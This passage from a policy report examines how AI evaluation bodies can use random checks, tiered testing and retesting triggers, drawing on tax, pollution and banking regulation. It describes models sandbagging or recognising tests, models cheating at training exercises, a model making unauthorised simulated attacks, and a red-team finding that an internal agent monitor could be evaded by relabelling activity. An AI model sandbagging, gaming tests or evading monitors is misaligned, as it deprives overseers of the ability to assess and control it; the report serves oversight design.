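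Their own method, Adaptive Bin Sampling, starts with a model that predicts how much unpaid tax each return would yield. It can select a few returns with the highest predictions outright. It sorts the rest into groups with similar predictions, chooses a group at random with better odds for groups with higher predictions, and then picks a return at random from that group. Every return therefore has a known chance of selection, and analysts can correct for the unequal odds by giving more weight to returns that were less likely to be picked. A return with a 1 in 20 chance, for example, counts as 20 returns.

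The table compares this method with three others. Bias is how far the estimate of average under-reporting was from the truth, averaged over 20 runs, and spread is the standard deviation between runs.

| How the method chose returns | Unpaid tax found | Bias | Spread | Audits that found almost nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predictions only | $43.6m | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Highest predictions, with 10% at random | $41.3m | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
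| Adaptive Bin Sampling (lower-spread version) | $40.5m | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |
| Entirely at random | $12.7m | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

Auditing only the people with the highest predictions found the most tax, but its lead over the next two methods was within the margin of error. Entirely random selection found less than a third as much and audited many more people who owed nothing. Making 10% of the audits random cut the bias by more than half.

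Henderson and colleagues prefer Adaptive Bin Sampling because it is designed to give an unbiased estimate, and federal agencies are under pressure to produce statistically valid figures. But its estimates varied far more from run to run. With bias and spread combined, estimates were typically wrong by about 10% for the 10% mixture, 19% for selecting only the highest predictions, and 25% for Adaptive Bin Sampling. An evaluation body has no duty to publish an unbiased estimate, so the simple mixture looks like the better method for it to use.

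Neither method would give precise estimates with 15 studies a year instead of 600 audits. Suppose a body studies the ten highest-scoring models on a list of 100 and picks five of the other 90 at random. Each of the 90 has a 1 in 18 chance of being picked, so each flawed model among the five counts as 18 in the estimate. If the body finds four flawed models in the top ten and none among the five, it will estimate that the whole list contains four. One flawed model among the five would raise the estimate to 22.

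### How many random tests are enough

A body may only want to know whether its low scores are hiding anything serious. If a share *f* of low-scored models have a serious flaw, and the body tests *n* of them at random, then:

chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 5% of models have a serious flaw, the body needs 59 tests for a 95% chance of finding at least one. By the same formula, a few clean results prove little. The last column of this table gives the highest flaw rate at which every test would still come back clean 5% of the time.

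| Random tests | Chance of finding a flaw if 5% of models have one | If every test is clean, the rate is probably below |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 45% |
| 10 | 40% | 26% |
| 20 | 64% | 14% |
| 30 | 79% | 10% |
| 59 | 95% | 5% |

Even if ten randomly chosen low-scored models all pass, a quarter of the low-scored models could still be seriously flawed. A body that announced "we checked ten at random and found nothing" would be accurate but would reassure people far too much.

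The formula assumes a very long list. On a short one, each test that finds no flaw also removes a candidate, so the body needs slightly fewer tests. If four of 85 low-scored models are flawed, 45 tests are enough, but that is more than half the list. The formula also assumes that a test always finds the flaw. If tests catch only half of serious flaws, as the IRS suspects of its audits, the formula gives 119 tests.

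The UK institute completes about 15 full studies a year, so 59 would take it four years even if it did nothing else, and most of the models would be out of date by then. Ten institutes sharing a list could reach 60 in a year with six random tests each, if they agreed on what counts as a serious flaw.

### How likely a check has to be to deter

Deterrence can require much less testing, because a firm may behave well to avoid a check that never comes. Suppose a firm gains *g* by breaking a rule, for example by skipping a safety test to release a model sooner. If an inspector catches it, the firm forfeits the gain and loses *L* as well. If *p* is the chance of an inspection, and inspectors always notice a breach, then:

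expected result of a breach = (1 − p) × g − p × L

The firm does better by complying once this falls to zero, which happens when:

p ≥ g / (g + L)

If a firm gains g = 1 by breaking a rule and, when inspected, loses that gain plus a penalty of L = 9, a 10% chance of inspection is enough to deter it. If L is only 1, the chance has to be 50%. If there is no penalty, inspection has to be certain, because a firm that is caught loses only a gain it would not have had by complying.

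More inspections can't make up for penalties that are smaller than the profit from breaking the rules. Hampton describes a man who took £60,000 to dump toxic waste and was fined £30,000. He kept the difference, so in the formula his L was less than zero, and a guaranteed visit from an inspector would not have deterred him. In another case, a company saved over £250,000 by evading waste licensing for two years and was fined £25,000.

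Weak tests raise the required inspection rate too. If inspectors notice only half of all breaches, the firm in the first example will be deterred only if it expects an inspection at least 20% of the time. If they notice fewer than one in ten, even certain inspection will not deter it.

The regulator must also stick to its plan. Once it believes that a firm is complying, it will be tempted to skip a visit that seems unnecessary, and a firm that realizes this can start cutting corners. A lottery removes the temptation if the regulator publishes the rate of checks in advance, keeps the draw secret and carries out every check drawn. This also stops staff from quietly skipping an awkward developer and gives developers no grounds to complain that they were singled out.

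### Whether reputation can replace a penalty

In the EU, L can be a fine, but evaluation bodies elsewhere mostly can't impose one. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* points out that CAISI has no permanent legal standing. Brundage and colleagues write that existing rules contain few substantive standards and mostly require companies to have some kind of safety and security policy. A random check will therefore often test only whether a developer has kept its own promises, and the penalty for breaking one may be only embarrassment.

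Fear of embarrassment does encourage compliance to some extent. Brightmine's *Education or enforcement* describes a literature review, conducted for Britain's workplace safety regulator, that found enforcement led firms of all sizes to comply partly because they feared harm to their business, including their reputation. The review also found some evidence that advice works less well without the possibility of enforcement. These firms faced legal penalties as well as bad publicity, so the review is weak evidence that publicity alone would be enough.

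How much a check harms an AI developer's reputation depends heavily on what it finds. The UK institute has broken the safeguards of every system it has tested, so one more broken safeguard would surprise few people. Evidence that a company had not done what it publicly said it did would be much more damaging, especially with customers and regulators. Findings that stay private do little harm to a developer's reputation.

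Voluntary testing also lets a developer refuse a check. Suppose that refusing brings bad publicity that harms the developer by R, but lets it keep the gain from its breach. As long as refusing harms it less than being found out, the developer expects g − p × R from a breach, and complies only if p is at least g / R. With g = 1 and R = 2, the required rate is 50% instead of 10%, and increasing L makes no difference. If R is less than 1, even a check that is certain to happen doesn't deter the breach.

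A body that relies on reputation should therefore try to make refusing a check more damaging to the developer. It can publish a list of the checks it asked for and the answers it got. It can also ask developers to commit in advance, so that a later refusal breaks a promise. Some developers have begun to make such commitments. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have publicly committed to giving independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. The public can hold each company to this specific promise, though the promise itself imposes no penalty.

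### What happens when firms can predict the check

American air pollution monitors provide unusually good evidence of what firms and officials do when they know the monitoring schedule. Many of the monitors that measure fine particles need staff to collect and analyse a filter, so the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lets hundreds of sites measure only one day in six. This costs about $21,000 a year per site, compared with $41,000 for daily measurement. The EPA publishes the calendar before each year begins. It chose a fixed cycle because a random schedule would have been harder to administer.

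*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) compared monitored and unmonitored days using 13 years of satellite images, which show particles in the air whether or not the monitor below is running. Around sites that monitored one day in six, particle pollution was 1.6% lower on monitored days, about the same as the difference between weekdays and weekends. There was no gap around sites that measured daily, and the gap around one-day-in-six sites disappeared when they closed. An innocent explanation is hard to find, because almost nothing else in nature or business follows a six-day cycle.

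More worryingly, the gap rose to more than 7% when a county's recent pollution was close to the legal limit, while there was almost no gap when its air had recently been clean. The penalties for breaking the limit fall on whole counties, and local governments seem to have played a part. In 346 cities and metropolitan areas, officials were 10% more likely on days when the monitors were running to issue a public warning asking people to pollute less.

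An AI developer that knows the date of a review could put extra staff on reading security alerts that week. It would have most reason to do this when its systems were close to failing, so a predictable schedule would make reviews least accurate in the most important cases.

A surprise test can still fail if the product can detect that it is being tested. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016, with software that detected an emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on only during the test. In normal driving, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

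Before the Volkswagen scandal, the EPA tested a few dozen vehicles a year in its own laboratory and chose some at random. This didn't reveal the fraud, because Volkswagen's software could detect a laboratory test whichever car the agency picked. Researchers at West Virginia University uncovered it by measuring emissions on the road. Krisher and Daly (2015) note that critics had called the EPA's tests predictable and outdated, which made cheating relatively easy.

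Volkswagen later agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and another $1.5 billion to settle civil claims. In the inspection game, this means L was very large, but the company presumably thought a test its software could recognise had almost no chance of catching it.

The EPA responded by making the content of its tests unpredictable. Bunker (2015), in *EPA Conducted Confirmatory Testing*, told carmakers that the agency might test any vehicle under conditions that drivers could reasonably expect in normal use. He also reminded them that they had to supply production vehicles on request. Good Morning America quotes another official, Chris Grundler, as saying that carmakers "don't need to know" what the new tests were.

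AI models, too, may recognise that they are being tested and behave differently, as O’Brien, in *Evaluation Awareness*, warns.

### Randomising within a developer

Inspectorates usually randomise which business they visit. This makes little sense for the largest AI developers, because there are so few that an evaluation body will want to visit them all every year. It can instead choose at random what to examine on each visit.

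An evaluation body can choose which version of a model to check. A developer might prepare one version for testers with particular care and then serve customers a slightly different one. To guard against this, the body can buy access through an ordinary account on a random day and repeat some of its earlier tests, much as the EPA can ask for a car off the production line. With the developer's help, it can also test versions saved partway through training. Charnock and colleagues explain that some deceptive behaviour may be visible during training but not in the final model. They add that developers can provide these versions cheaply and that testing them needn't delay a release.

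The body can also draw the risk area by lot. Suppose it has time for four tests of a developer in a year, and can choose from 20 combinations of five kinds of test and four versions. It should always run the most dangerous combination and draw the other three tests at random from the remaining 19. Each of those 19 then has about a 16% chance of selection, which is above the 10% that the firm in the first example needed to expect, but below the 20% needed if tests caught only half of all breaches. A developer that prepared only for the obvious test would be taking a real risk.

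Randomising the date is most useful for checking working practices. METR's main review of developers, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), covers whole companies and is meant to be repeated periodically, whether or not they have just released a model. A few random checks can easily miss a short lapse. A body that makes checks in two random weeks of the year has only a 4% chance of catching a one-week lapse and about a 75% chance of catching a six-month one.

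The body can avoid this problem by announcing its visit, then drawing days at random from the past year and asking to see the logs for those days. Using records also makes it practical to take large enough samples. A single developer may have hundreds of days of logs, thousands of training exercises and millions of transcripts of its AI agents at work. If monitoring failed on 5% of days, a random sample of 59 days would have at least a 95% chance of including a failure, and a small team might read the alerts from those days in a week or two. Charnock and colleagues suggest drawing a random sample of training exercises to see whether models can cheat at them. They think developers would lose little by sharing a sample, because such material is commercially sensitive mainly in bulk.

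Finding rare problems requires larger samples. To have a 95% chance of catching behaviour that appears in one in 1,000 transcripts, the body would need to sample about 3,000 transcripts. Software can screen that many, and people can read only the ones it flags and a small random selection of the rest.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests random audits of a register of who holds each advanced chip, to catch diversion. Inspectors wouldn't have to find every missing chip, because training a frontier model takes so many that diverting enough of them would probably show up in a sample. If 2% of the entries in a very long register were false, 149 random checks would have a 95% chance of finding at least one false entry.

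Safety claims are probably the most promising thing to check at random. Developers publish dozens of statements about what they test, monitor and restrict. An evaluation body could draw a few by lot and ask the developer for evidence within days. The standard is clear because the developer wrote the claim itself, and a false claim should hurt its reputation more than a broken safeguard would. The body could give a higher chance of selection to claims for which no outsider has seen evidence.

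The check has to go beyond paperwork, because even a completely accurate description of a system can fail to reveal a flaw. In March 2026, a METR employee working at Anthropic spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. The monitoring covered only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so an agent could avoid it entirely by changing a single setting to relabel its activity.

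### What random checks cost

The strongest argument against random checks is that they use expert time. If the UK institute spent two of its 15 yearly studies on randomly chosen models with low risk scores, it would use 13% of its capacity for about a 10% chance of finding a serious flaw, assuming that 5% of those models have one. After five years of clean results, it would know only that the share of such models with a serious flaw was probably below 26%, and the first models it tested would be long out of date. It would also have given up ten studies of higher-risk models. Targeted visits generally find more problems, as they did in Gujarat.

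In the tax simulation, choosing 10% of audits at random reduced the tax found by only about 5%, and sixty random audits a year are enough to improve a scoring formula. One or two AI studies are too few to do that, so a single institute should rarely spend a full study on a model it has picked by chance.

Many short checks would test the score much better than two full studies, and would take a fraction of the staff time. Suppose an expert needs three days per model to go beyond the automated tests, trying to break the model's safeguards and reading what it did. Fifty-nine such checks would take 177 working days, or most of one expert's year. That is less than 1% of the staff time of an institute with 100 employees, although a larger share of its specialists' time. Three-day checks would miss flaws that a full study might catch. If they find half of them, 59 clean results would show that the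 rate is probably below 10%.

Choosing at random which of a developer's claims to test has even smaller drawbacks, because the body would have tested that developer anyway. Its staff work somewhat less efficiently when they can't prepare for one subject. They may also draw an unimportant claim, but the body can make this less likely by leaving trivial claims out of the draw.

Unannounced visits put more of the burden on developers. Charnock and colleagues point out that nuclear and food inspectors routinely arrive without warning, but an AI company may need time to vet visitors, find staff to supervise them and set up secure laptops. It might also have to pause or change a large training run. They expect developers to be less willing to agree to such visits, and see little benefit in surprise where the company couldn't have altered the evidence anyway.

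Much of this burden comes from arranging site access at short notice. A body can arrange the vetting and equipment months ahead and keep only the subject of the check secret until the team arrives. Charnock and colleagues go further, proposing that evaluators work inside the company permanently. An evaluator who already has a desk and a company laptop can pick a date or a claim at random in the morning and ask for the records that afternoon.

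## How deep to test, and when to test again

Once an evaluation body has chosen a model, it has to decide whether to test it with a few days of computing or two months of expert work. If the test is too shallow, the body can clear a dangerous model. It also has to decide how long to rely on the result, because even a thorough test can be out of date by the time the developer adds its next feature.

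### Three levels of testing

In October 2024, the AI Security Institute described a pilot scheme in which the results of cheap tests decide whether expensive ones follow.

| Testing tier | What staff do | Time | What leads to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Run automated tests on many subjects | A few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting | First look at a model |
| Standard | Work out by hand how to get the most from the model, devise new attacks on its safeguards, read individual successes and failures | One to two weeks | Light tests suggest a worrying ability has risen above the previous best |
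| Elevated | Full red-teaming by experts, sometimes an uplift study | Several weeks | A large jump in ability, or worrying results from the standard tier |

The institute called this its ideal and said the scheme was still changing. It had little confidence that light tests show the most a model can do, and warned against drawing strong conclusions from them alone.

Testing in tiers saves staff time but takes longer. A model that goes through all three tiers in sequence needs at least five weeks, more than the 30 days of early access that American testers may get. For a model near the top of its ranking, a body should therefore book the experts before the light tier's results arrive, or start both tiers together.

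A model triggers the standard tier when it outperforms the previous best. This rule suits an institute that wants to follow the frontier, but it could miss an open-weight model that only matches last year's best closed one. Releasing such a model gives that ability to people whose access no company can cut off. A second trigger, set at a fixed level of ability, would catch it.

### What a quick test saves and what it misses

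Suppose a body has 40 models to test and four of them are dangerous. A quick test flags 80% of the dangerous models and 10% of the safe ones, which is 3.2 dangerous models and 3.6 safe ones on average. If the body then runs deep tests only on the flagged models, it runs about seven instead of 40. If a deep test catches 90% of the dangerous models it examines, the body finds 2.9 of the four on average and misses 1.1. Deep tests of all 40 would have missed 0.4.

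The body can also lower the quick test's threshold for flagging a model. If the test then flags 95% of dangerous models and 30% of safe ones, the number of deep tests roughly doubles and the number of missed dangerous models roughly halves.

| Method | Deep tests | Dangerous models found | Dangerous models missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep test for every model | 40 | 3.6 | 0.4 |
| Quick test first | 6.8 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
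| More suspicious quick test first | 14.6 | 3.4 | 0.6 |

The third method needs about as many deep tests as the UK institute can run in a year. In general, a body should set the bar for its quick test based on how many deep tests it can run, and the bar is too high if it leaves experts idle.

These figures assume that the body knows how accurate its tests are. In practice, it would judge the quick test by comparing it with the deep one, which can't reveal a dangerous model that passes both. Suppose a fifth dangerous model recognises that it is being tested and deliberately underperforms, so both tests clear it. The body would still record accuracy of 80% and 90%, but it would miss 2.1 dangerous models instead of 1.1. Deep tests of all 40 models would not catch this one, and neither would deep tests of a few randomly chosen models that the quick test had cleared.

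Overlap between the tests' errors is harmful when an evaluation body relies on the deep test to show what the quick one missed. In other cases it can help. If the four original models were the only dangerous ones and the deep test missed only models that the quick test had also missed, the total would fall from 1.1 to 0.8, because the deep test would catch every dangerous model that reached it.

Both tests could fail together if they use too little computing power, rely on the same weak technique for drawing out abilities, or cover the same narrow part of a subject. The AI Security Institute found that a model's performance can vary greatly between different kinds of hacking, so a poor result in one kind is weak evidence about the others. The second test has to differ in kind, for example by using another team's methods or by examining the model's internal workings as well as its answers,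 because more of the same testing won't fix these problems. The institute listed as an open scientific question how far one tier's results can predict the next tier's. An evaluation body can help answer it by sending a few cleared models to the deeper tier every year.

### How much testing is proportionate

In the EU, the depth of testing is also a legal question. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, an article in Science, explain how the principle of proportionality applies when a regulator requires developers to evaluate their models. Several of the article's contributors work at the EU AI Office, though they wrote in a personal capacity. EU law sets three conditions:

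- An evaluation is suitable if it provides at least a minimum of useful information about the risk. It should reflect real conditions, detect meaningful changes in ability, relate to the specific harm and follow sound measurement practice.
- It is necessary if no other evaluation provides as much information with less burden on the developer.
- It is balanced if the burden doesn't clearly outweigh the benefit.

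The burden of testing includes money, staff time and intrusion into the developer's business. It depends on the developer's size and on how much of the difficulty the developer caused itself. By that reasoning, a company that hands over a model a week before its release date has a weak case for complaining that testing will delay the release.

The article compares three tests of whether a model can find and exploit unknown faults in open-source software. HonestCyberEval is the cheapest and gives the model strong hints, including the sections of code that contain the faults. BountyBench is closer to the work of a security expert but takes more effort to set up. CyberGym covers the most faults, is the most realistic, and appears to be the most expensive. A regulator could begin with HonestCyberEval and move to the others if it saw signs of higher risk.

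This suggests making a quick test easier than the real task, for example by pointing the model to the fault it has to exploit. A model that fails even with this hint is unlikely to succeed without it, while success with the hint is much weaker evidence that the model could manage alone. Such a test therefore produces many false alarms and few false negatives, which is appropriate for a first tier. The reasoning doesn't hold if the model is holding back or had too little computing power to finish, so staff should check why it failed before they clear it.

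Mougan and colleagues admit that nobody has a good method for weighing an evaluation's information against its burden. They leave that decision to informed judgement, and add that the EU's precautionary principle gives regulators a strong reason to keep testing until they are confident about the risk. The UK institute and CAISI don't have to satisfy EU law, but they depend on developers' goodwill, so they too have reason to ask whether a less burdensome test would provide the same information.

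### Stopping a test early

A body can also save work within a single test. Evaluators usually run every task a fixed number of times, even after the result has become clear. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces a free tool, optstop, that stops testing when more runs would add little.

The tool keeps a running estimate of the model's success rate, with an uncertainty range, for each task and for the whole group of tasks. It stops sampling when the range is narrow enough or has stopped changing. Otherwise, the test runs to its planned end. The tool requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%, because evaluators may need to know about even a single rare success.

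*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch) reports that the method cut the number of runs by 57% to 97% in nine trials, with the same overall conclusions as the full runs. In the example of 200 tasks with ten runs each, between 60 and 860 of the 2,000 runs remained. The possible reduction is smaller for a test with fewer planned repeats.

The trials covered low, medium and high success rates, but they used public benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics and science, where a run is short. Evaluators can make far fewer attempts at a long simulated attack. Kimi K3 completed its network attack in one of ten attempts, so testers who stopped after five would have had an even chance of missing that success. Evaluators can test the tool safely by running a full evaluation while the tool records where it would have stopped.

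Optstop saves computing but barely reduces the cost of expert time. The best use of the saved computing is probably to give uncertain tasks a larger budget, since models often do better with more computing.

### How much confidence an audit can give

Tests of a model can't show whether its developer follows its own safety rules. Brundage and colleagues propose checking this through audits of whole companies, with four levels of assurance. The level describes how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves, whether the conclusion is favorable to the company or not.

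| Level | Time | Main access | Rough cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks to a few months | Remote use of several versions of a model, some internal documents | $300,000–$600,000 | Abilities that take skill to draw out, gaps between documents and practice |
| 2: moderate | Months | Samples of training logs, safety documents, interviews with staff | $1 million or more | Problems in systems the auditors didn't sample, hidden training runs |
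| 3: high | Several years | All models and all relevant decisions | Several million dollars a year | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
| 4: very high | Continuous | Also computing hardware and tamper-evident records | Several million dollars a year | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

The costs are very uncertain, but even at the lower price, CAISI's whole annual budget of $10 million would pay for at most ten audits at the second level. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought only the first level was achievable immediately. They recommended it for every frontier developer, with the second level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They thought the third and fourth levels might become feasible during 2027 with enough investment.

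The two lower levels can uncover mistakes and sloppiness but are unlikely to uncover fraud. At the first level, auditors mostly take the company's word for what they can't see. A bad finding at this level can be enough to act on, but a clean one supports only a narrow claim, such as that three weeks of remote testing revealed no serious hacking ability. An evaluation body should state the level next to every clean result and ask for it when reading other people's audits, including those that six American companies have agreed to commission.

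### When a bank outgrew its supervisors

The depth of scrutiny has to change as the subject changes, and even a scheme with sensible levels of it can move a case between them too slowly. Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender to technology companies, is a well-documented example. The Federal Reserve's *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), led by Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision, examined what went wrong.

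The bank's parent company grew from $71 billion in assets at the end of 2019 to $211 billion two years later. The Federal Reserve supervises banks with more than $100 billion through a separate programme with more staff and stricter standards. It measured size as a four-quarter average, which lags when a bank is growing fast, and some of the stricter rules also had transition periods. The bank moved to the large-bank programme in 2021 but did not receive its first full ratings under it until August 2022. It would not have faced the Federal Reserve's stress test, which estimates a bank's losses in a severe recession, until 2024.

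By then the bank no longer existed. It had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. On 9 March 2023, depositors withdrew more than $40 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

The review put the blame first on the bank's board and managers. It also found that supervisors had not appreciated how serious the bank's weaknesses were as it grew, and that when they did find weaknesses, they had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. In late 2021, they had criticised its planning for sudden withdrawals. When the bank failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. Supervisors were preparing to lower their rating of how it managed interest-rate risk, but it collapsed before they did.

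Northern Rock received less scrutiny because of a favourable rating, while the extra scrutiny that the rules required for Silicon Valley Bank came late. Scrutiny of an AI developer could also come late, because the revenue test in California's and New York's laws uses the previous year's revenue, and a small, obscure company can become important by releasing one very capable model. An evaluation body should therefore increase scrutiny when it expects a developer to reach the frontier, using signs such as a large purchase of chips, and should have a deeper review ready to start at once.

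### What should trigger a new test

In 2024, the AI Security Institute proposed retesting models after events that could raise the risk. It listed new tools, such as web search, and services that let customers fine-tune a model (train it further for their own purposes). It also listed a new record on general benchmarks, and discoveries by outsiders that make existing models more capable or easier to misuse. Brundage and colleagues add serious incidents. The next table suggests where to start testing after each of these events.

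| Event | What may have changed | What to repeat first |
|---|---|---|
| The model gets new tools or can handle longer texts | It may finish tasks that it used to fail | Agent tasks |
| Customers can fine-tune the model | They may remove refusals or add skills | Safeguard tests on a fine-tuned copy |
| A new version does much better on general benchmarks | Dangerous abilities may have risen too | All automated tests |
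| The model causes an incident | An estimate of its behaviour or safeguards may be wrong | Tests that imitate the incident, on related models too |
| Someone finds a cheaper way to draw out abilities | Old results may understate many models at once | Automated tests on the most capable models, then on the rest if results jump |

The last event is the easiest to overlook because no developer has changed anything. When an outsider publishes a better agent program, every earlier result can immediately become an underestimate of what the models can do. Nobody has a duty to report this, so the evaluation body needs a staff member to watch for such discoveries.

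The alternative to triggers is a fixed interval, such as one review a year. It is simple and doesn't depend on anyone noticing a change, but it is slow at current rates of progress. AISI's findings are consistent with a doubling every four months in the length of the hacking tasks that leading models can finish alone. At that rate, the length grows eightfold between annual reviews and by about two-thirds between quarterly ones. These figures describe the best models available at each date, so they matter most for reviews of developers. A single released model changes less unless its developer updates it.

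Triggers respond faster but miss some changes. A developer may not report a change, or may describe a large one as routine. Many small updates can add up to a large change even if none is big enough to trigger a test. An evaluation body also can't see most changes to models that a company uses internally.

Too many triggers are also a problem. Suppose five leading developers each make 20 notable changes a year, of which four are dangerous. A quick test with the accuracy in the first example would flag about five changes per developer, or 24 in all, which is more than the number of full studies the UK institute does in a year. Follow-up tests therefore have to be narrow. If a model has gained a web browser, testers can examine what it does with the browser without retesting its knowledge of chemistry.

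The two methods work best together. A body could run the automated tests after every trigger, and at least every three months for each leading developer's best model even if nothing seems to have changed. A developer's management and safety culture change more slowly, and Brundage and colleagues suggest a deep review of them once or twice a year. They also want software to monitor released models continuously for changes in behavior.

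They propose that each audit result name the model's version, its safeguards and how customers access it, and that the result lapse automatically if any of these changes materially. They acknowledge that experts have not agreed on how large a change must be to count. Until experts agree, an evaluation body can list in each result the changes that would void it, and add an expiry date to cover changes it did not foresee.

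### Heavier scrutiny for past offenders

A developer's conduct can also affect when it next faces scrutiny. In *Enforcement Leverage When Penalties Are Restricted* (1988), the economist Winston Harrington tried to explain why most American firms seemed to obey pollution rules although inspections were rare and fines were small. He argued that a regulator can get more compliance from the same number of inspections if it treats firms according to their record.

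Suppose complying costs a firm £30,000 a year and the maximum fine is £100,000. If the regulator inspects all firms equally, each needs at least a 30% annual chance of inspection, because otherwise the expected fine is less than the cost of complying. Harrington's regulator instead divides firms into two groups. In this example, ordinary firms have a 10% chance of inspection and pay no fine if they fail, while firms in the target group have a 20% chance and pay the full fine if they fail. An ordinary firm that fails moves to the target group, and a target firm that passes moves back.

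The expected fine in the target group is £20,000, which is too little to deter a firm that looks only one year ahead. But a firm that complies also gains a 20% chance each year of returning to the ordinary group, where it can expect about ten years without a failed inspection. If the firm values next year's money at 95% of this year's, that chance is worth about £26,000. The total incentive to comply is about £46,000, so the firm complies.

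At any time, a third of the firms are in the target group and complying, and the regulator inspects 13% of all firms a year. If it inspected all firms equally at that rate, none would comply.

The other two-thirds of the firms break the rule until an inspector catches them. *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations* (Friesen, 2001) shows that Harrington's scheme has no advantage over equal treatment if the regulator wants every firm to comply all the time. This is the main reason for caution in applying the scheme to AI. An evaluation body might tolerate a first late report or missing document, but it can't tolerate even one release of a model that helps someone make a biological weapon.

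Friesen also found a version that needs fewer inspections, in which the regulator moves firms into the target group at random and lets them out only when they pass an inspection. In the example, the regulator could move 10% of ordinary firms into the target group each year and inspect only firms already in it. Target firms would have the same reasons to comply, but the regulator would inspect only 6.7% of all firms a year, half as many as before. The method stops working if complying is very expensive or the regulator wants nearly all firms to comply.

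Harrington's model fits real behaviour only roughly. In *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006), people played the part of firms in a laboratory, and their compliance changed less sharply than the model predicts. *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted* (Raymond, 1999) points out that the model's results depend heavily on assuming that all firms are alike and that the regulator knows their compliance costs. The results may not hold otherwise, and AI developers are not alike.

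The puzzle may also have a simpler explanation. *Firms' Compliance to Environmental Regulation* (Nyborg and Telle, 2006) found that Norwegian regulators were lax about minor violations, which were common, but credibly threatened harsh punishment for serious ones, which were less common. Ordinary fear of punishment could account for that pattern.

### What escalation achieved for American air pollution

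The best estimates of what escalation achieves come from a study of enforcement by the US Environmental Protection Agency. The agency puts plants with serious or repeated violations into a "high priority" category, which brings more inspections, deadlines for repairs and higher fines. *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) models how plants decide whether to invest in cleaner equipment under this system. It estimates that if all violators had faced the same fines, with total fines unchanged, the damage from pollution would have risen by 164%. Keeping pollution at its actual level without escalation would have required raising fines by 519%.

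The working-paper version, Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2018), shows how the system treated more than 100,000 plants between 2007 and 2013.

| Status of plant | Chance of inspection in a quarter | Average fine per quarter |
|---|---|---|
| No outstanding violation | 8.5% | $40 |
| Ordinary violator | 23.4% | $610 |
| High-priority violator | 39.6% | $8,050 |

About 88% of plants were never out of compliance, and only 4% were ever high-priority violators. By these figures, even with escalation, about 86% of the agency's inspections were at plants with no outstanding violation, because most plants had none.

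One oil refinery in Texas entered the high-priority category in 2011, after workers caused a leak by closing a valve that should have stayed open. The next year, it was fined twice as much for a small release as it had been for similar ones in the past. It left the category in 2013, after two investments in pollution control. Among high-priority plants that had invested in the previous quarter, 49% returned to full compliance, 26% became ordinary violators and 25% stayed in the category. None of the plants that hadn't invested left the category.

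These results support escalating penalties more than escalating inspections, because Blundell and colleagues varied the fines in their model and left the inspection policy unchanged. Most evaluation bodies can't fine anyone, so they can't expect gains of this size. A smaller result offers them some hope. High-priority status itself, apart from the fines and inspections that came with it, was as bad for a plant as a fine of $10,900 a quarter. Blundell and colleagues think this may reflect damage to the plant's reputation. A public list of developers with unresolved findings might have a similar effect, although plants on the agency's list also knew that the agency had legal power over them.

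More escalation is not always much better. In the working paper, doubling the fines for high-priority plants cut pollution damage by less than 3%.

### Whether a good record should earn lighter scrutiny

If developers face more scrutiny for bad conduct, it seems fair that they should face less for good conduct. Rewarding good conduct can also encourage more of it. *Self-Policing in a Targeted Enforcement Regime* (Stafford, 2008) uses a model of environmental enforcement to show that firms look for their own violations more often, and disclose and repair more of them, if the regulator treats them more gently later for doing so. AI evaluation bodies could use the same incentive, since they rely on developers for much of what they know.

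But a developer's record describes its past models. A restaurant with five good inspections usually has the same kitchen and cook at the sixth, whereas a developer's next model may have a new design, new training and abilities its predecessors lacked. GPT-6 Astra, for example, carried out unauthorised attacks in AISI's simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A body that had relaxed its tests because of those earlier models would have tested less closely when the behaviour got worse.

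Even if the models were alike, five clean results would be weak evidence because the true rate of serious flaws could still be as high as 45%, as with random checks. A clean record may also only reflect shallow testing, so credit for it should depend on how deep the earlier tests were.

It makes sense to assess the developer separately from the model. Some habits carry over from one model to the next, such as reporting incidents promptly, fixing faults quickly and describing test results honestly. If a developer has shown these habits over several reviews, evaluators could request fewer documents from it and repeat only a sample of its internal tests. But each new model should still go through the light tier, and evaluators should use its own results to decide whether to test it more deeply.

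Reducing checks on a developer is safer when the reason for doing so will still hold next year. *The Harrington Paradox Squared* proposes that regulators consider whether a firm has adopted cleaner technology as well as its past record. An AI developer could similarly earn fewer random checks by installing logs that its staff can't alter, or by giving evaluators a permanent way to compare the model they tested with the one customers use. Either measure would make later checks cheaper and more reliable, whatever the next model is like.

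Developers should also lose lighter scrutiny more easily than they earn it. One concealed incident or false statement should end it at once, and a promise to improve should not restore it. A quarter of the high-priority plants that had invested in repairs were still high-priority three months later, so an evaluation body should test a developer's fix before restoring lighter scrutiny.

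## Who sets the priorities and who grants access

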